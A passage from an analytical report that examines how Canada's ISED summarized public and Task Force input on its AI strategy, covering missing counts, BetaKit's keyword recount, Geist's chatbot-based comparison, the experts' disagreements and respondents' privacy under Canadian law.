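ISED summarizes the nearly 300 supplementary papers and letters by type of sender but doesn't say how many each group sent. Businesses wanted secure Canadian infrastructure, immigration reform, tax incentives, and rules that favour small Canadian-owned firms. They also asked for risk-based frameworks and certification in line with international standards. Government organizations called for human rights assessments, mandatory transparency, independent oversight, and shared national data platforms. Non-government organizations wanted comprehensive regulation, strong copyright protection, Canadian-owned data centres, and research that includes union, Indigenous, and feminist perspectives.

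None of the summaries of the three groups' papers mentions environmental harm. The word "climate" appears once, as a field in which businesses want AI projects. It would be odd if no NGO had complained about data centres' use of water and power, since 41 organizations did so in an open letter in October. But the organizations that cared most may have stayed away from the consultation.

*AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*, a paper from the NGO OpenMedia, recommended clear labels on AI-generated content and a broad public consultation "now", which implies that the group did not think ISED's consultation qualified as one. ISED's paragraphs on NGOs mention stakeholder consultations in general terms but not labels. It is unclear whether ISED included OpenMedia's paper among the 300. Scassa notes that the Summary does not mention the controversy over the consultation, which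 she considers an important part of its outcome.

### Many, but how many?

In its three pages on the public's answers, ISED gives no count or percentage for any theme. Instead, it says that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for talent, that concerns about premature deployment "were widespread", and that skepticism about AI champions "runs deep". These pages use "many" four times but never "most", "some" or "few".

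Words like "many" could cover almost any quantity. Under the pillar on champions, which had four questions, ISED writes that "many" respondents warned of an AI bubble. If those questions drew the average number of answers, ISED had about 10,000 to read. "Many" could mean 200 of them (2%) or 4,000 (40%), and a minister might reasonably ignore the first figure but not the second.

A poll from the same period shows what readers miss when a report leaves out the numbers. meadowlakeNOW's *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,687 Canadians by Alex Kohut of North Poll Strategies, which asked what Solomon should treat as a top or very high priority. Laws to ensure ethical and safe use got 60%, more efficient government 34%, investment in AI research 28%, and removing regulation to help Canadian firms compete 24%. In ISED's style, Kohut could have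 written that respondents emphasized safety laws, efficiency, investment and deregulation. That would be true, but readers couldn't tell that safety laws had more than twice the support of deregulation.

When ISED released the Summary in February, BetaKit pointed out the missing numbers and asked who, and how many, had stressed the need for talent or worried about privacy and jobs. ISED also reports conflicting calls for robust regulation and rapid growth without indicating how often people expressed each, and Attard-Frost says the result is a "false consensus".

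Even where ISED acknowledges disagreement, it doesn't report what share of stakeholders held each view. It writes that stakeholders "were divided" between optimism and skepticism, then gives supporters and critics half a sentence each. The Pixel Envy blog post *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy* calls this passage accurate but says it gives the impression that the two sides carry similar weight. That may well be true, but ISED offers no evidence either way.

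Readers interpreted the results differently. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported "deep skepticism". The Wire Report's *Canadians concerned about AI's impact on environment, children* (2026) named two worries in its headline, though ISED does not mention children in its account of the public's answers. That worry may have come from the experts' reports. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) told its clients that "many" members of the public wanted to move beyond pilot projects. ISED had written only that "respondents stressed" this, without saying how many.

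ISED could have prevented this fairly easily. Its pipeline had already sorted the answers by theme, so its staff should have been able to count the answers under each theme and publish the totals, as the British water commission did. ISED may have doubted that its labels were accurate enough for counting. If so, that would have been worth telling readers relying on words like "many" and "widespread".

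### From the body to the conclusion

The tone also changes between ISED's account of the public's answers and its conclusion. On page 9, ISED writes that respondents urged "a cautious, sovereignty-focused approach" that would prioritize the public interest, sustainability and democratic values. On page 15, it writes that respondents and stakeholders want "a balanced approach" that "drives innovation" while protecting sovereignty, ethics and public trust. ISED still mentions the public interest and democratic values in the conclusion, but no longer mentions caution or sustainability.

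The conclusion covers the Task Force as well as the public, so it could not just repeat page 9. The balanced approach probably came from ISED's summary of the experts' reports, which says Canada must "balance innovation with ethics, sovereignty and inclusivity". But ISED attributes this approach to everyone together. A reader who starts with the conclusion would not learn that ISED had described the public as more cautious.

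Respondents wanted data centres to use less energy and water, but in the conclusion, "participants" want Canada to expand its computing capacity "using renewable energy". That idea appears in ISED's summary of the experts' reports but not in its account of the public's answers. Renewable power might lower emissions, but it would not reduce the water a data centre uses for cooling. The conclusion also omits the skepticism about generative AI and the demands for creators' consent and payment.

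Scassa makes a similar comparison for regulation. She finds calls throughout the body for "meaningful regulation", modernized rules, strict regulation of generative AI with penalties, and strict liability laws. The conclusion, she writes, mentions only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks. It then reports a "general consensus" that people's trust in AI depends on how open, accountable and well governed it is, and names certification, outside audits and literacy programs as ways to support this. Without a legal framework, she argues, these tools amount to soft law and self-regulation, or standards that nobody has to follow. She calls the reported agreement "a rather convenient consensus" around the approach the government was probably going to take anyway.

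Her comparison is mostly right but needs two qualifications. ISED keeps strict liability laws in its conclusion, though only as a security measure for critical assets, and lists "risk-based regulation" among the key themes in its introduction. Respondents themselves had also asked for certification, audits and literacy programs, and ISED kept the milder requests about trust but left out the penalties.

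ISED's web page on the results, which most people would probably read before a 19-page document, is closer to the body of the report than to its conclusion. It lists clear regulations, strong oversight, enforcement of compliance, and strict liability among the themes. This makes it less likely that regulation was deliberately left out of the conclusion. It may have dropped out through repeated summarizing, especially if a language model wrote part of the text.

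The Summary was ambiguous enough for two law professors to expect different policies. Scassa suspected the government would choose voluntary measures. Geist thought trust and safety were a major public concern, and expected the strategy to include audits, transparency and risk-based regulation.

Near the end of the conclusion, ISED adds that its statements are summaries and "are not relaying a granular view of the consultations themselves". This warning is useful but should have come before page 7. Readers can accept that a summary leaves out detail, but the warning sits awkwardly below "general consensus" and "opinion was clear" on the same page, because a claim of consensus is about how many people agreed.

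### BetaKit's recount

In April 2026 BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers. Its journalists started with four themes from ISED's Summary: economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms. They used SketchEngine, a tool for analyzing large collections of text, to find common terms in the answers, then reviewed the results and built a list of keywords for each theme. The list for ethical harms included "ethics" and "privacy", and the list for productivity included "efficiency" and "automation". They then ran a short script to count the keywords in the submissions.

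The script found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of "entries" and words about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. The ten most common word families were, in order, ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as concerned about AI's harms as excited about its economic benefits, and described the public as divided.

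BetaKit's script applies the same rule to every answer, and anyone with the keyword lists could run it again and get the same result. BetaKit explained its steps more clearly than ISED did, though its article gives only examples of the keywords. The figures suggest that ethics and the environment were not fringe subjects in the consultation, but they do not show what people thought about either.

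### What a keyword can't show

A keyword search can identify the topics a response mentions but not the position it takes on them. "Ethics rules are strangling our start-ups" would count toward ethical harms, though the writer is complaining about the rules. "Economic growth is no excuse for spying on workers" would probably count toward economic benefits, though the writer is objecting to surveillance.

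The search also misses people who make a point without using its keywords. The invented nurse's answer is about both productivity and privacy, but it contains none of the keywords BetaKit gives as examples. Policy staff are more likely than nurses to write "productivity" and "privacy", so keyword counts tend to favour people who write like policy staff.

The two leading figures also don't show that the public was divided. One answer can contain both kinds of words, and it is not unusual to want to grow the industry but protect privacy. If every entry that mentioned harms also mentioned growth, the percentages could be the same and there would be no opposing camps. To find out how many people favoured growth over caution, BetaKit would have to report the overlap and read some of the answers. When Kohut made people choose in his poll, 60% preferred a government that was skeptical of AI and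 40% preferred one that supported it. His respondents were different people answering a different question, but the result shows how a near tie in mentions could hide a clear preference.

Some of the words came from ISED. Seven of the ten most common word families appear in the questions themselves:

- "sector" and "industry", in three questions each;
- "risk", in two;
- "ethics", "investment", "environment" and "talent", in one each.

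An eighth, "education", appears in the name of a pillar. People often repeat a question's words when they answer it, so BetaKit's count may partly reflect the wording of the questionnaire.

"Environment" is the most awkward case, because ISED used it only in the phrase "business enabling environment". A founder who called Canada's business environment too bureaucratic would have used the word without referring to nature. BetaKit does not say whether its list for environmental harms included "environment" by itself. If it did, the 27% is too high by an unknown amount. "Ethics" came first even though only one question contained a related word, so repetition is a weaker explanation there.

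Another possible explanation is that some answers came from chatbots. Kohut suspected that people had used AI to get through a long questionnaire, which would mean "a robot telling a robot what to do". A chatbot asked for a policy recommendation can easily write about ethical and responsible innovation, whether or not its user cares about ethics. Organized campaigns raise the same problem. The library federation, for example, had told its members to use certain keywords consistently.

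BetaKit also makes a doubtful comparison with ISED's Summary, suggesting that productivity, at 21%, may matter less to people than ISED implied by listing AI adoption as the second major theme. ISED listed the themes in the order of its pillars, so second place does not indicate importance. Only three of the 26 questions were about adoption. If people answered all the questions equally often, those three would get about 12% of the answers, so 21% is not obviously low.

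### What is an "entry"?

BetaKit uses "entries", "responses" and "submissions" loosely and never says whether an entry is one answer or everything one person wrote. It found more than 89,000 mentions of economic growth, in 35% of entries. That is an average of roughly four mentions in each of about 22,600 answers, or more than 22 from each of about 4,000 respondents. An entry seems more likely to be one answer, but a few organizations writing at length could explain the higher average.

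We can learn very little about the share of people who mentioned a topic from the share of answers that did. If 35% of answers mentioned growth, those mentions could have come from only about 870 people, or 8% of respondents, each mentioning it in all 26 of their answers, or they could have been spread across every respondent.

The figures also vary within the article. Harms appear in 34.6% of entries at the start, but ethical harms appear in 32% further down. Perhaps the higher figure combines ethical and environmental harms. In that case the overlap would have to be:

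32% + 27% − 34.6% = 24.4%

About nine in ten entries with an environmental keyword would then also contain an ethical one. That much overlap would be surprising if each entry were a single answer, but less so if it were everything one person wrote. The simpler explanation may be that BetaKit ran the count more than once with slightly different keyword lists. Either way, a gap of one percentage point between benefits and harms is too small to mean anything when the harm figure varies by more than two points.

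### A flavour of the discussion

Carole Piovesan, the lawyer who took part in the 2018 federal consultation, was not surprised that ISED's Summary had so little detail. She told BetaKit that such documents are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was" and of the policy direction. She also said people in these consultations usually write somewhat more about preventing harm, since the aim is to shape policy with the risks in mind.

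That is a reasonable defence of a short summary. Officials drafting a strategy need to know which arguments exist, and a good argument from one person may be more useful to them than a slogan from a thousand. But it does not justify expressions such as "general consensus", which describe how much support a view had as well as its content. ISED could have summarized the arguments without words of quantity, or backed those words with counts.

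BetaKit reports no objection from the minister's office to its figures, but no alternative figures either.

Nobody else appears to have published a recount of the public's answers. Geist's rerun with two AI tools covered only the Task Force reports. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used AI characters to study how people might react to 20 policies in the finished strategy. The characters were based on responses to a survey of adult skills, not on the consultation's answers, and the paper states that its results are not estimates of Canadian public opinion.

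### How to do a sound recount

Working from ISED's spreadsheet, a small team with a few weeks to spare could improve on both the Summary and BetaKit's count.

The team would start with duplicates. If the same person submitted the form twice, with identical answers and personal details, one copy should go. Campaign messages from different people should stay in the file, marked as a group. To find near-copies, a script can break each answer into every run of five consecutive words and compare them:

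similarity = runs that both answers contain / distinct runs in either answer

An answer of 54 words has 50 overlapping five-word runs. If two answers of that length share 30 runs, they have 70 distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 30/70, or 0.43. Two answers written independently would normally score close to zero. The script would still miss reworded campaign answers, which the team would have to find by reading.

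Next, the team would count respondents and answers separately. Attard-Frost reports that the file contains demographic data and descriptions of respondents' jobs, which suggests that it keeps each person's answers together. If so, the team can give two figures for every theme: the share of respondents who raised it at least once, and the share of answers to each question that raised it. People who answered 20 questions had more chances to raise a theme than people who answered two, so it would help to show the two groups separately.

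People would then have to read the answers from a random sample of respondents. A sample of 600 would contain about 3,400 answers, which would take one reader about 57 hours at a minute each. The resulting percentages would have a margin of error of at most four points for the consultation's 11,300 respondents, not for Canadians in general. Two people should label every answer independently and blind, and the team should publish how often they agreed. At least one pair would need to read French, because a search for "ethics" will not find "éthique".

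The readers would need a codebook, which defines each theme and gives examples of what belongs there. They could draft it from a few hundred answers outside the sample, so that they are not limited to the themes ISED chose. An entry for environmental harm might read as follows:

> Include energy, water and land use, emissions, and waste from AI or data centres. Exclude "business environment" and "regulatory environment". Record separately any claim that AI will help the environment. Note whether the respondent wants to stop, limit or accept the activity.

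The last instruction matters most because following it records people's position on a topic as well as the fact that they mentioned it. The codebook should also have a theme for uses of AI that people reject outright, and a label for answers that don't fit any theme.

Once the sample was labelled, the team could test BetaKit's keywords or a language model against the human labels. If either was accurate enough on a theme, the team could use it to count that theme in the remaining answers and correct the totals for its known errors. If neither was, the team could still report the percentages from the sample.

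Finally, the team should publish the codebook, the keyword lists, the script, and the label and row number of each answer. Anyone who thinks "regulatory clarity" belongs under deregulation could then move it there and see how much the totals change.

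## Summarizing the Task Force's 32 reports

The Task Force's 28 members wrote 348 pages of advice. ISED summarized it in about three and a half pages, using the same approach as for the public's answers. Speed is a weaker justification for that approach here, because at two minutes a page one person could read all 32 reports in less than 12 hours. A BetaKit reporter read them all within days of their release for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*.

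### What the experts agreed on

According to BetaKit, the members mostly agreed that Canada was a leader in AI research but was slow to turn that research into products and lacked computing power and capital. Most wanted the government to move quickly. Many also wanted it to buy more Canadian AI and fix its existing support programs.

Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser who now runs the company Aperture AI, also read the reports. He wrote on LinkedIn that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", according to BetaKit. He saw tensions between picking winning companies and building broad ecosystems, and between moving fast and taking time to build trust. In some cases, he wrote, these were "genuinely different theories of how Canada should position itself".

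Khan's judgment fits the economic advice better than the advice on trust. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, wrote that Canada must "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" about AI or face a backlash and lose many of its investments, though she also proposed a list of AI's risks to guide regulators. Taylor Owen, who directs a think tank on media and technology at McGill University, treated distrust as a reason to regulate companies. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* traces AI's harms to corporate incentives that are largely free of democratic oversight.

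### Where they disagreed

The table compares five of the reports. Most members wrote mainly about their own pillar. A dash means published accounts of the report include no position on the question.

| Member | Regulation | Sovereign computing | Grants or government purchasing | Chosen firms or a broad base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Bergen, Council of Canadian Innovators | No sweeping rules now | As much Canadian control and technology as possible | — | — |
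| Olivier Blais, Moov AI | A voluntary trust label | Less reliance on foreign systems, without rebuilding everything | A fund to pay for public projects and subsidize private ones | AI skills for workers beyond engineers |
| Marc Etienne Ouimette, Digital Moment | — | A national computing cluster as a hedge against outside shocks | Tax credits that also cover adapting AI models | Broad adoption |
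| Taylor Owen, McGill University | Stronger online harms and privacy laws, and a new regulator | — | — | — |
| Patrick Pichette, Inovia Capital | — | Low-cost data centres for countries that want control of their data | Government contracts worth over C$1 billion each | National champions such as Cohere |

The Task Force split most clearly over regulation. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) found that industry groups favoured light regulation, while academics wanted laws now. Bergen argued that Canada was too late to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that might emerge later. Daniel Debow, the chair of Build Canada, told Solomon to "avoid new regulations", not revive AIDA, and apply existing laws to AI. If the government had to write rules, Debow wanted them light and ready within six months.

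Other members wanted to ban some uses of AI outright. Mary Wells, the dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, would sort AI systems into tiers of risk, with "red lines" for those too dangerous to allow. Doyin Adeyemi, the law student, would prohibit real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt. She also wanted chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

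Owen proposes bringing AI platforms under an amended Online Harms Act and strengthening the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. A new digital safety commission would audit companies' algorithms and could penalize them for breaking the rules. Parliament had passed neither act, though Owen calls them existing frameworks. The bills containing them died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Owen did not want a standalone AI law, so he and Debow could both say that Canada should rely on other laws. But Debow wanted to apply those laws as they stood, while Owen wanted to rewrite them and create a regulator to enforce them. A summary saying that both supported "using existing laws" would be accurate but would leave out most of their disagreement.

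Nearly everyone invoked sovereignty when discussing computing, but they meant different things by it. Bergen wanted "as-Canadian-as-possible" computing under full Canadian legal control. Garth Gibson, an executive at the data storage company VDURA, proposed three national data centres of 10 megawatts each to start, with international cloud providers among the operators. If one of those operators were American, US authorities could still obtain the data under the CLOUD Act, which is what Bergen wanted to prevent. Ian Rae, who runs the cloud company Aptum, proposed, as a compromise, a law requiring foreign cloud companies to hand operational authority over critical services to a Canadian entity. Sam Ramadori of LawZero wanted Canada to pool computing power with other middle-sized countries.

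The dispute over money is harder to reduce to two sides. Sonia Sennik, who runs the start-up accelerator Creative Destruction Lab, asked for "procurement over grants", with the government as an early customer of promising firms. James Neufeld, the founder of the software company samdesk, complained that grants tie up talent in "zombie" companies with no commercial success. Ramadori also did not want "yet another tax incentive or funding program" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*).

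Blais, by contrast, wanted a new fund to subsidize AI projects. Michael Serbinis, the head of the health technology company League, asked for C$9 billion in new financing. His plan included a C$5 billion sovereign wealth fund, which would invest in growing companies instead of giving them grants.

Pichette went furthest in backing a chosen firm, asking the government to declare Cohere its "national LLM [large language model] champion" and give it contracts in the public service and defence. Hemmadi points out that Pichette's firm, Inovia, is a major investor in Cohere. Serbinis wanted a handful of champions, whose founders would get bigger tax breaks and Solomon's phone number. Ouimette preferred to spread AI through the economy, writing that "a single moonshot project" would not define Canada's future. Ajay Agrawal, of the University of Toronto, had proposed five moonshots, but he defined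 them by public goals, such as cutting patients' waits for treatment tenfold, rather than by company.

Some requests don't fit any of these arguments. Natiea Vinson of the First Nations Technology Council asked for C$5.2 billion to close the First Nations connectivity gap by 2030. David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, wanted no new AI agencies, only a temporary group to study other countries' plans. His advice would rule out Owen's commission and several other members' ideas.

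### Geist's comparison

ISED reports almost none of these conflicts. It says that stakeholders "were divided" in its account of the public's answers, but never mentions a disagreement between members in its account of the Task Force. It also attributes ideas to "several experts" or "many reports" without naming anyone, so readers can't tell, for instance, that an investor in Cohere asked the government to make Cohere a champion.

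Geist noticed the missing conflicts after he uploaded all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, and asked each for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He compared the results with ISED's summary and argued that ISED had softened the experts' advice into "government-speak" and created "an illusion of consensus".

He complained that ISED failed to convey the experts' urgency. In his account, the experts said Canada already had the research and talent but failed to act on them, and was losing influence by delaying. He said ISED treated the pillars as parallel priorities and acknowledged few trade-offs. He also complained that it failed to convey the experts' disagreements, especially over regulation.

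Geist's comparison used only the Task Force reports, so his mistaken claim that the government had not posted the public's answers does not affect it.

### Two of his examples, checked

Geist says that some experts saw grants as counterproductive because they shield firms from market discipline without bringing them customers. Sennik's and Neufeld's reports support his description. Geist also says that ISED "simply doesn't engage with the issue", but ISED does discuss government purchasing. It reports that experts wanted the government to act as an "anchor customer", and that there was "broad consensus" on modernizing procurement.

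ISED's summary leaves out the criticism of grants. It lists "moonshot funding and grants" among the investments that experts recommended and mentions commercialization vouchers. An official working from the summary would probably add a purchasing program and keep the grants, whereas Sennik wanted purchasing to take priority over them. Geist is therefore right that the trade-off is missing, although he makes it sound as if ISED ignored purchasing altogether.

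His example about regulation is better supported. ISED reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks", and says that an approach with "robust regulation" is "seen as essential" for public confidence. Debow and Bergen plainly disagreed, but readers would not learn from ISED's summary that any expert had advised against new rules.

ISED's summary also leaves out the clearest proposals from members who wanted strict rules. It mentions "tiered risk assessments", which resemble Wells's plan, but not the top tier, where Wells would forbid the use of AI. It also omits Adeyemi's bans and Owen's commission. It keeps milder proposals for dashboards, trust labels, auditing platforms and campaigns to "demystify AI operations". Owen had blamed the harms on companies' incentives, which a campaign to explain AI to the public would not change.

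ISED divided the material by pillar, which may explain part of this. Wells, Owen and Adeyemi were in the trust group, while Debow was in the adoption group and Bergen was in the group on scaling champions. If ISED had summarized trust only from the trust group's reports, it could have missed Debow's and Bergen's objections to new rules. But its summary of trust includes trust labels, which Blais proposed from the adoption group, so ISED seems to have used other groups' reports too. The division by pillar also can't explain why ISED left out Owen's commission, since he was in the trust group.

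Geist's other examples are mixed. He says readers won't find criticism of slow government in ISED's summary, but it does report complaints about bureaucracy and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours". Hemmadi writes in *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say* that members feared paperwork would drive data centres away. ISED reduces this to a need to address gaps in "permitting processes" and leaves out the possible loss of data centres.

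On capital, he is right that ISED avoids the political choices. Pichette wanted the government to require Canada's eight largest pension funds to put 1% of their assets into a new venture capital fund for five years. ISED's summary mentions only "refined tax and venture capital frameworks". People with savings in those funds might have strong views on this proposal, but they could not learn about it from the summary.

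### How far his method can be trusted

Michael Geist's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), which ChatGPT generated, is gentler than his post. It reports a "striking level of consensus on diagnosis", describes the disagreements as mostly about "second-order questions", and concludes that the reports present "a coherent picture".

On regulation, ChatGPT made an error much like ISED's. It described the dispute as a disagreement about sequencing, not "opposition to regulation itself". That may be fair to Bergen, who objected largely to the timing, but it is not fair to Debow, whose first preference was no new rules at all. So a language model can soften a conflict even when the user asks for conflicts and has no strategy to defend.

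ChatGPT's summary shares other weaknesses that critics found in ISED's. It refers to "some" and "many" submissions but gives no counts and names no members. Geist's post doesn't quote or name any Task Force member to support his examples, and it doesn't give the exact wording of his requests or the versions of the tools. He shared ChatGPT's summary but not Perplexity's. His request for disagreements probably affected the results, since a model told to list disagreements will usually produce some, even from reports that mostly agree. ISED says it used its pipeline to identify "common themes", and may never have asked for disagreements.

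Accounts from people who read the reports are better evidence for Geist's charge than the summaries from his two chatbots. Comparing one machine-written summary with another shows that they differ, but not which is closer to the reports, so the chatbots' summaries alone would be weak evidence. BetaKit's reporter found a "fractured but urgent road map", and Hemmadi's articles quote members who directly contradict each other on regulation.

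Elena Yunusov, the executive director of the Human Feedback Foundation, also compared the reports with ISED's text. In Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?*, she says ISED "toned down" many of the more concrete ideas, which she accepts may be normal in a summary. Her main example is open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. She found it "again and again" in the reports, and Pineau recommended it to "break the monopoly of AI", but ISED does not mention it. Political caution does not easily explain the omission, because Yunusov considers open source uncontroversial.

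Bergen was more positive in the same article, although ISED had left out his objection to regulation. He said the consultation reflected "a real effort" to understand AI's place in the economy, and that the tension between optimism and skepticism "shouldn't be seen as a contradiction".

Attard-Frost applies the charge of "false consensus" to the whole Summary, including its calls for both robust regulation and faster building of infrastructure. These calls can be compatible, since a country could approve data centres quickly and still ban some uses of AI. Some of the agreement the Summary describes is also real. BetaKit, too, found that the reports commonly called for the government to take the lead in buying Canadian AI. The charge fits best where ISED reports support for "robust regulation" but leaves out the members who opposed new rules.

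### Who softened the advice?

Officials, rather than the language models, may have softened the text. Scassa points out that people put a spin on findings "all the time", and officials preparing a strategy have an obvious reason not to publicize disagreement about it among the minister's own advisers. They may also have softened the text out of habit, because government summaries usually avoid taking sides between named experts.

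Scassa also notes that Geist could make his criticism only because ISED had published the reports and disclosed its use of AI. That makes it hard to accuse ISED of hiding the disagreement in any strict sense. Some of the disagreement was already public. *Build Canada's Debow calls for no new regulations, capital gains breaks* (Hemmadi, 2025) had reported Debow's position in December. On 23 January, *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (Osman, 2026) reported that several members wanted the government to address AI's risks to individual citizens. Solomon said he had read the reports himself, so the omissions probably misled him less than they misled members of the public who read only the Summary.

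The instructions to the models are another possible cause. In *To build AI trust, the federal government should show us its prompts*, Soltys thinks many people would have been unhappy if the government had not used AI for this work, but asks it to publish its prompts. The prompts would show whether ISED told the models to look for disagreement. Readers would also need the models' original output to find out what officials changed afterwards.

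The 32 reports are public, so outsiders can already test part of this. They could have several models summarize the reports twice, once with a request for common themes and once with a request for themes and disagreements. If the disputes over grants and regulation were missing only from the common-theme summaries, ISED's instructions could explain much of the softening. If the disputes appeared in both sets, the officials who edited the text would be the more likely cause.

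## Handling respondents' data and disclosing the use of AI

The Task Force members signed their reports and expected the public to read them. Most respondents to the online consultation were private individuals, and some wrote about their jobs, employers and personal experiences. ISED processed their answers with language models from four companies and then put the answers online. In February, Attard-Frost asked how ISED had protected respondents, and ISED does not appear to have replied.

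### What the Privacy Act requires

Canada's *Privacy Act* (1985) governs how federal ministries collect, use and share personal information, which it defines as recorded information about an identifiable individual. This includes a person's employment history and, with a few exceptions, their opinions. The invented nurse's view that AI should not be used in triage is therefore personal information if someone could work out who the nurse is.

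Under the Privacy Act, a ministry may collect personal information only if the information relates directly to one of its programs or activities, and it normally has to tell people the purpose. It can then use the information, or share it outside the ministry, for that purpose or a consistent one without asking for consent. The Act also allows sharing on other grounds, such as a court order.

Summarizing people's answers about AI policy clearly fits the purpose of asking for them. Using a language model to do it probably fits too, because these rules concern the purpose, not the tool. Ministries must also take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, but only if they use it in a decision that directly affects the person. Filing an answer under the wrong theme would probably not break that rule.

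### What ISED told respondents

ISED's *Privacy Management Framework* (2025) requires a privacy notice to state the legal authority and purpose for collecting the information, the official record system that covers it and the consequences of refusing. The notice must also mention the rights to correct the information and to complain to the Privacy Commissioner. The list does not include software, so a notice could meet every requirement without mentioning AI.

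It is unclear whether the October 2025 notice told respondents that AI would read their answers. ISED's web page on the consultation now presents the results and has no privacy notice or mention of AI reading the answers, but that does not show what the form said while it was open. Solomon confirmed to Global News in December, after the consultation had closed, that AI had been used. ISED warned people about the use of AI in advance in its next AI consultation, in July 2026.

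Under the framework, ISED's privacy staff also help write warnings against including personal information in comments. These warnings have limits, because people explaining how AI affects their work will usually describe that work.

ISED may have collected some respondents' names. OpenMedia called the consultation "anonymous", but Attard-Frost reports that names "have been removed" from the published file, which implies that ISED had them. Both could be right if giving a name was optional. People could also send submissions by email, which usually shows the sender's name and address.

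### Did ISED follow Treasury Board guidance?

ISED says its methodology and use of AI "conform to" guidance from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments. The statement links to a general page on responsible AI use and does not name a document. Scassa takes the guidance to be the guide on generative AI.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* is strictest about personal information. Public servants must not enter it into publicly available AI tools, because doing so would be an unlawful disclosure if the supplier kept a copy. They may enter it into systems that the government controls or configures, if the right privacy and security safeguards are in place. The guide also advises them to consider where the data will be stored and to opt out of letting suppliers train on it.

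Public servants are also expected to check model output against trusted sources or with an expert colleague, and departments should test its quality in both English and French. Policy staff may use generative AI, but they should validate anything they plan to use as evidence and be open about significant uses, including in "stakeholder engagement". They should not use it to recommend or make policy.

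Under the guide's current text, anyone disclosing the use of generative AI should, "at a minimum", name the system and version. ISED fell short of that minimum because it did not give the versions of Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. However, the text dates from August 2026, six months after ISED published its Summary, and the wording may have been different when ISED did the work.

ISED's claim to conform is hard to test because much of the guide consists of best practices that departments can adapt to each use. A record of how ISED assessed the pipeline's privacy risks would help. A department considering a generative AI tool must ask its privacy officials whether it needs a privacy impact assessment, which identifies risks to individuals and ways to reduce them. Under ISED's own framework, if the privacy director decides a full assessment isn't necessary, staff write a privacy analysis instead.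 If ISED followed its own rules and the pipeline handled personal information, it should have one of these documents. ISED has published neither, but someone could request whichever exists under the Access to Information Act.

The stricter Directive on Automated Decision-Making almost certainly does not apply. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits it to systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant someone a permit or benefit. ISED sorted answers into topics such as "talent", which did not affect whether anyone received a benefit. The guide also lists research and document drafting as outside the directive's scope.

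The same guide, dated June 2025, before the consultation opened, nevertheless suggests that departments consider complying with the directive voluntarily when a system supports policy decisions. To comply, ISED would have had to assess the pipeline's impact, check its quality and report publicly. The directive's rules on recourse would have mattered less, since respondents had no individual decisions to appeal. ISED has not said whether it considered voluntary compliance.

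### Opting out and training

Attard-Frost objects that respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers. ISED has not disputed this, and a copy of the original form would show whether respondents had any choice. The Privacy Act probably did not require an opt-out, but offering one would have added little work. If the respondents who wrote 5% of the answers had asked for a human reader, staff would have had 3,230 answers to read, which would have taken about 27 hours at 30 seconds each.

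Attard-Frost also asks whether anyone used the answers to train a language model or to fine-tune one, which means adjusting an existing model with extra examples. ISED could have done the fine-tuning itself. Many Canadians would want to know, since *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy*, by Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Dufresne (2025), reported that 88% have some concern about the use of their information to train AI.

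ISED has not said whether the responses were used to train AI models. AI companies' contracts with business and government customers commonly rule out training on the customer's data, so the suppliers probably did not train on what ISED sent them. ISED could settle this by publishing the relevant contract terms and saying whether it fine-tuned any models.

The question also matters less than it did before February, because any AI company can now download the answers, and the dataset's ISED record lists an open government licence. It still matters for the material that ISED removed before publication, such as names.

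### What "internal" means

Attard-Frost asks whether any data went abroad, noting that three of the four models came from American companies and that ISED says only that its pipeline was "internal". That word may just mean that ISED's staff built and ran the workflow. Their program could still have sent each answer over the internet to a supplier's computers and received a theme in return. Customers usually access GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash this way, through servers run by the developer or a large cloud provider. Cohere lets customers run Command A on their own machines, so ISED could have kept that part of the work in-house.

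The use of American models doesn't prove that data left Canada, because a US company can run its model in a Canadian data centre. The CLOUD Act would still apply to anything the company stored there, but the company would have little to hand over to US authorities if the contract required it to delete each answer immediately after processing.

ISED's obligations under its own framework also depend on how it classed its AI suppliers. Contracts should bar service providers from using personal information for anything except ISED's program. If ISED instead discloses the information to a third party for a purpose consistent with the original one, its privacy notice has to include a way for people to consent. If ISED treated the AI companies as third parties, it should have asked for respondents' consent first.

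Attard-Frost's question covers collecting the answers as well as analyzing them, so it also applies to the survey tool, SimpleSurvey. The tool is Canadian, but that does not show where it stores data.

ISED could answer these questions without revealing anything about respondents by publishing a short table that lists each tool's operator, where its computers were, how long the operator kept the text and whether the operator could train models on it. Most of the text was going to be published, so a transfer abroad would have done less harm than a leak of health records. But Solomon had given Canadian control of sensitive data as a reason for the new strategy, and his department has not said who held the public's answers.

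### Could someone identify a respondent?

Publishing the answers poses a privacy risk regardless of where the models ran. Attard-Frost found that the file still contains demographic data, descriptions of jobs and employers, and personal anecdotes that could identify respondents. ISED has not said whether it screened the answers for personal details or sensitive business information.

A respondent who writes "I'm a nurse in Sudbury" cannot be identified from that alone. If the nurse also mentions working nights in an emergency department and describes a mistake made by a particular piece of software, colleagues might be able to identify the nurse, though a stranger could not. The nurse's employer could then read the nurse's other answers too.

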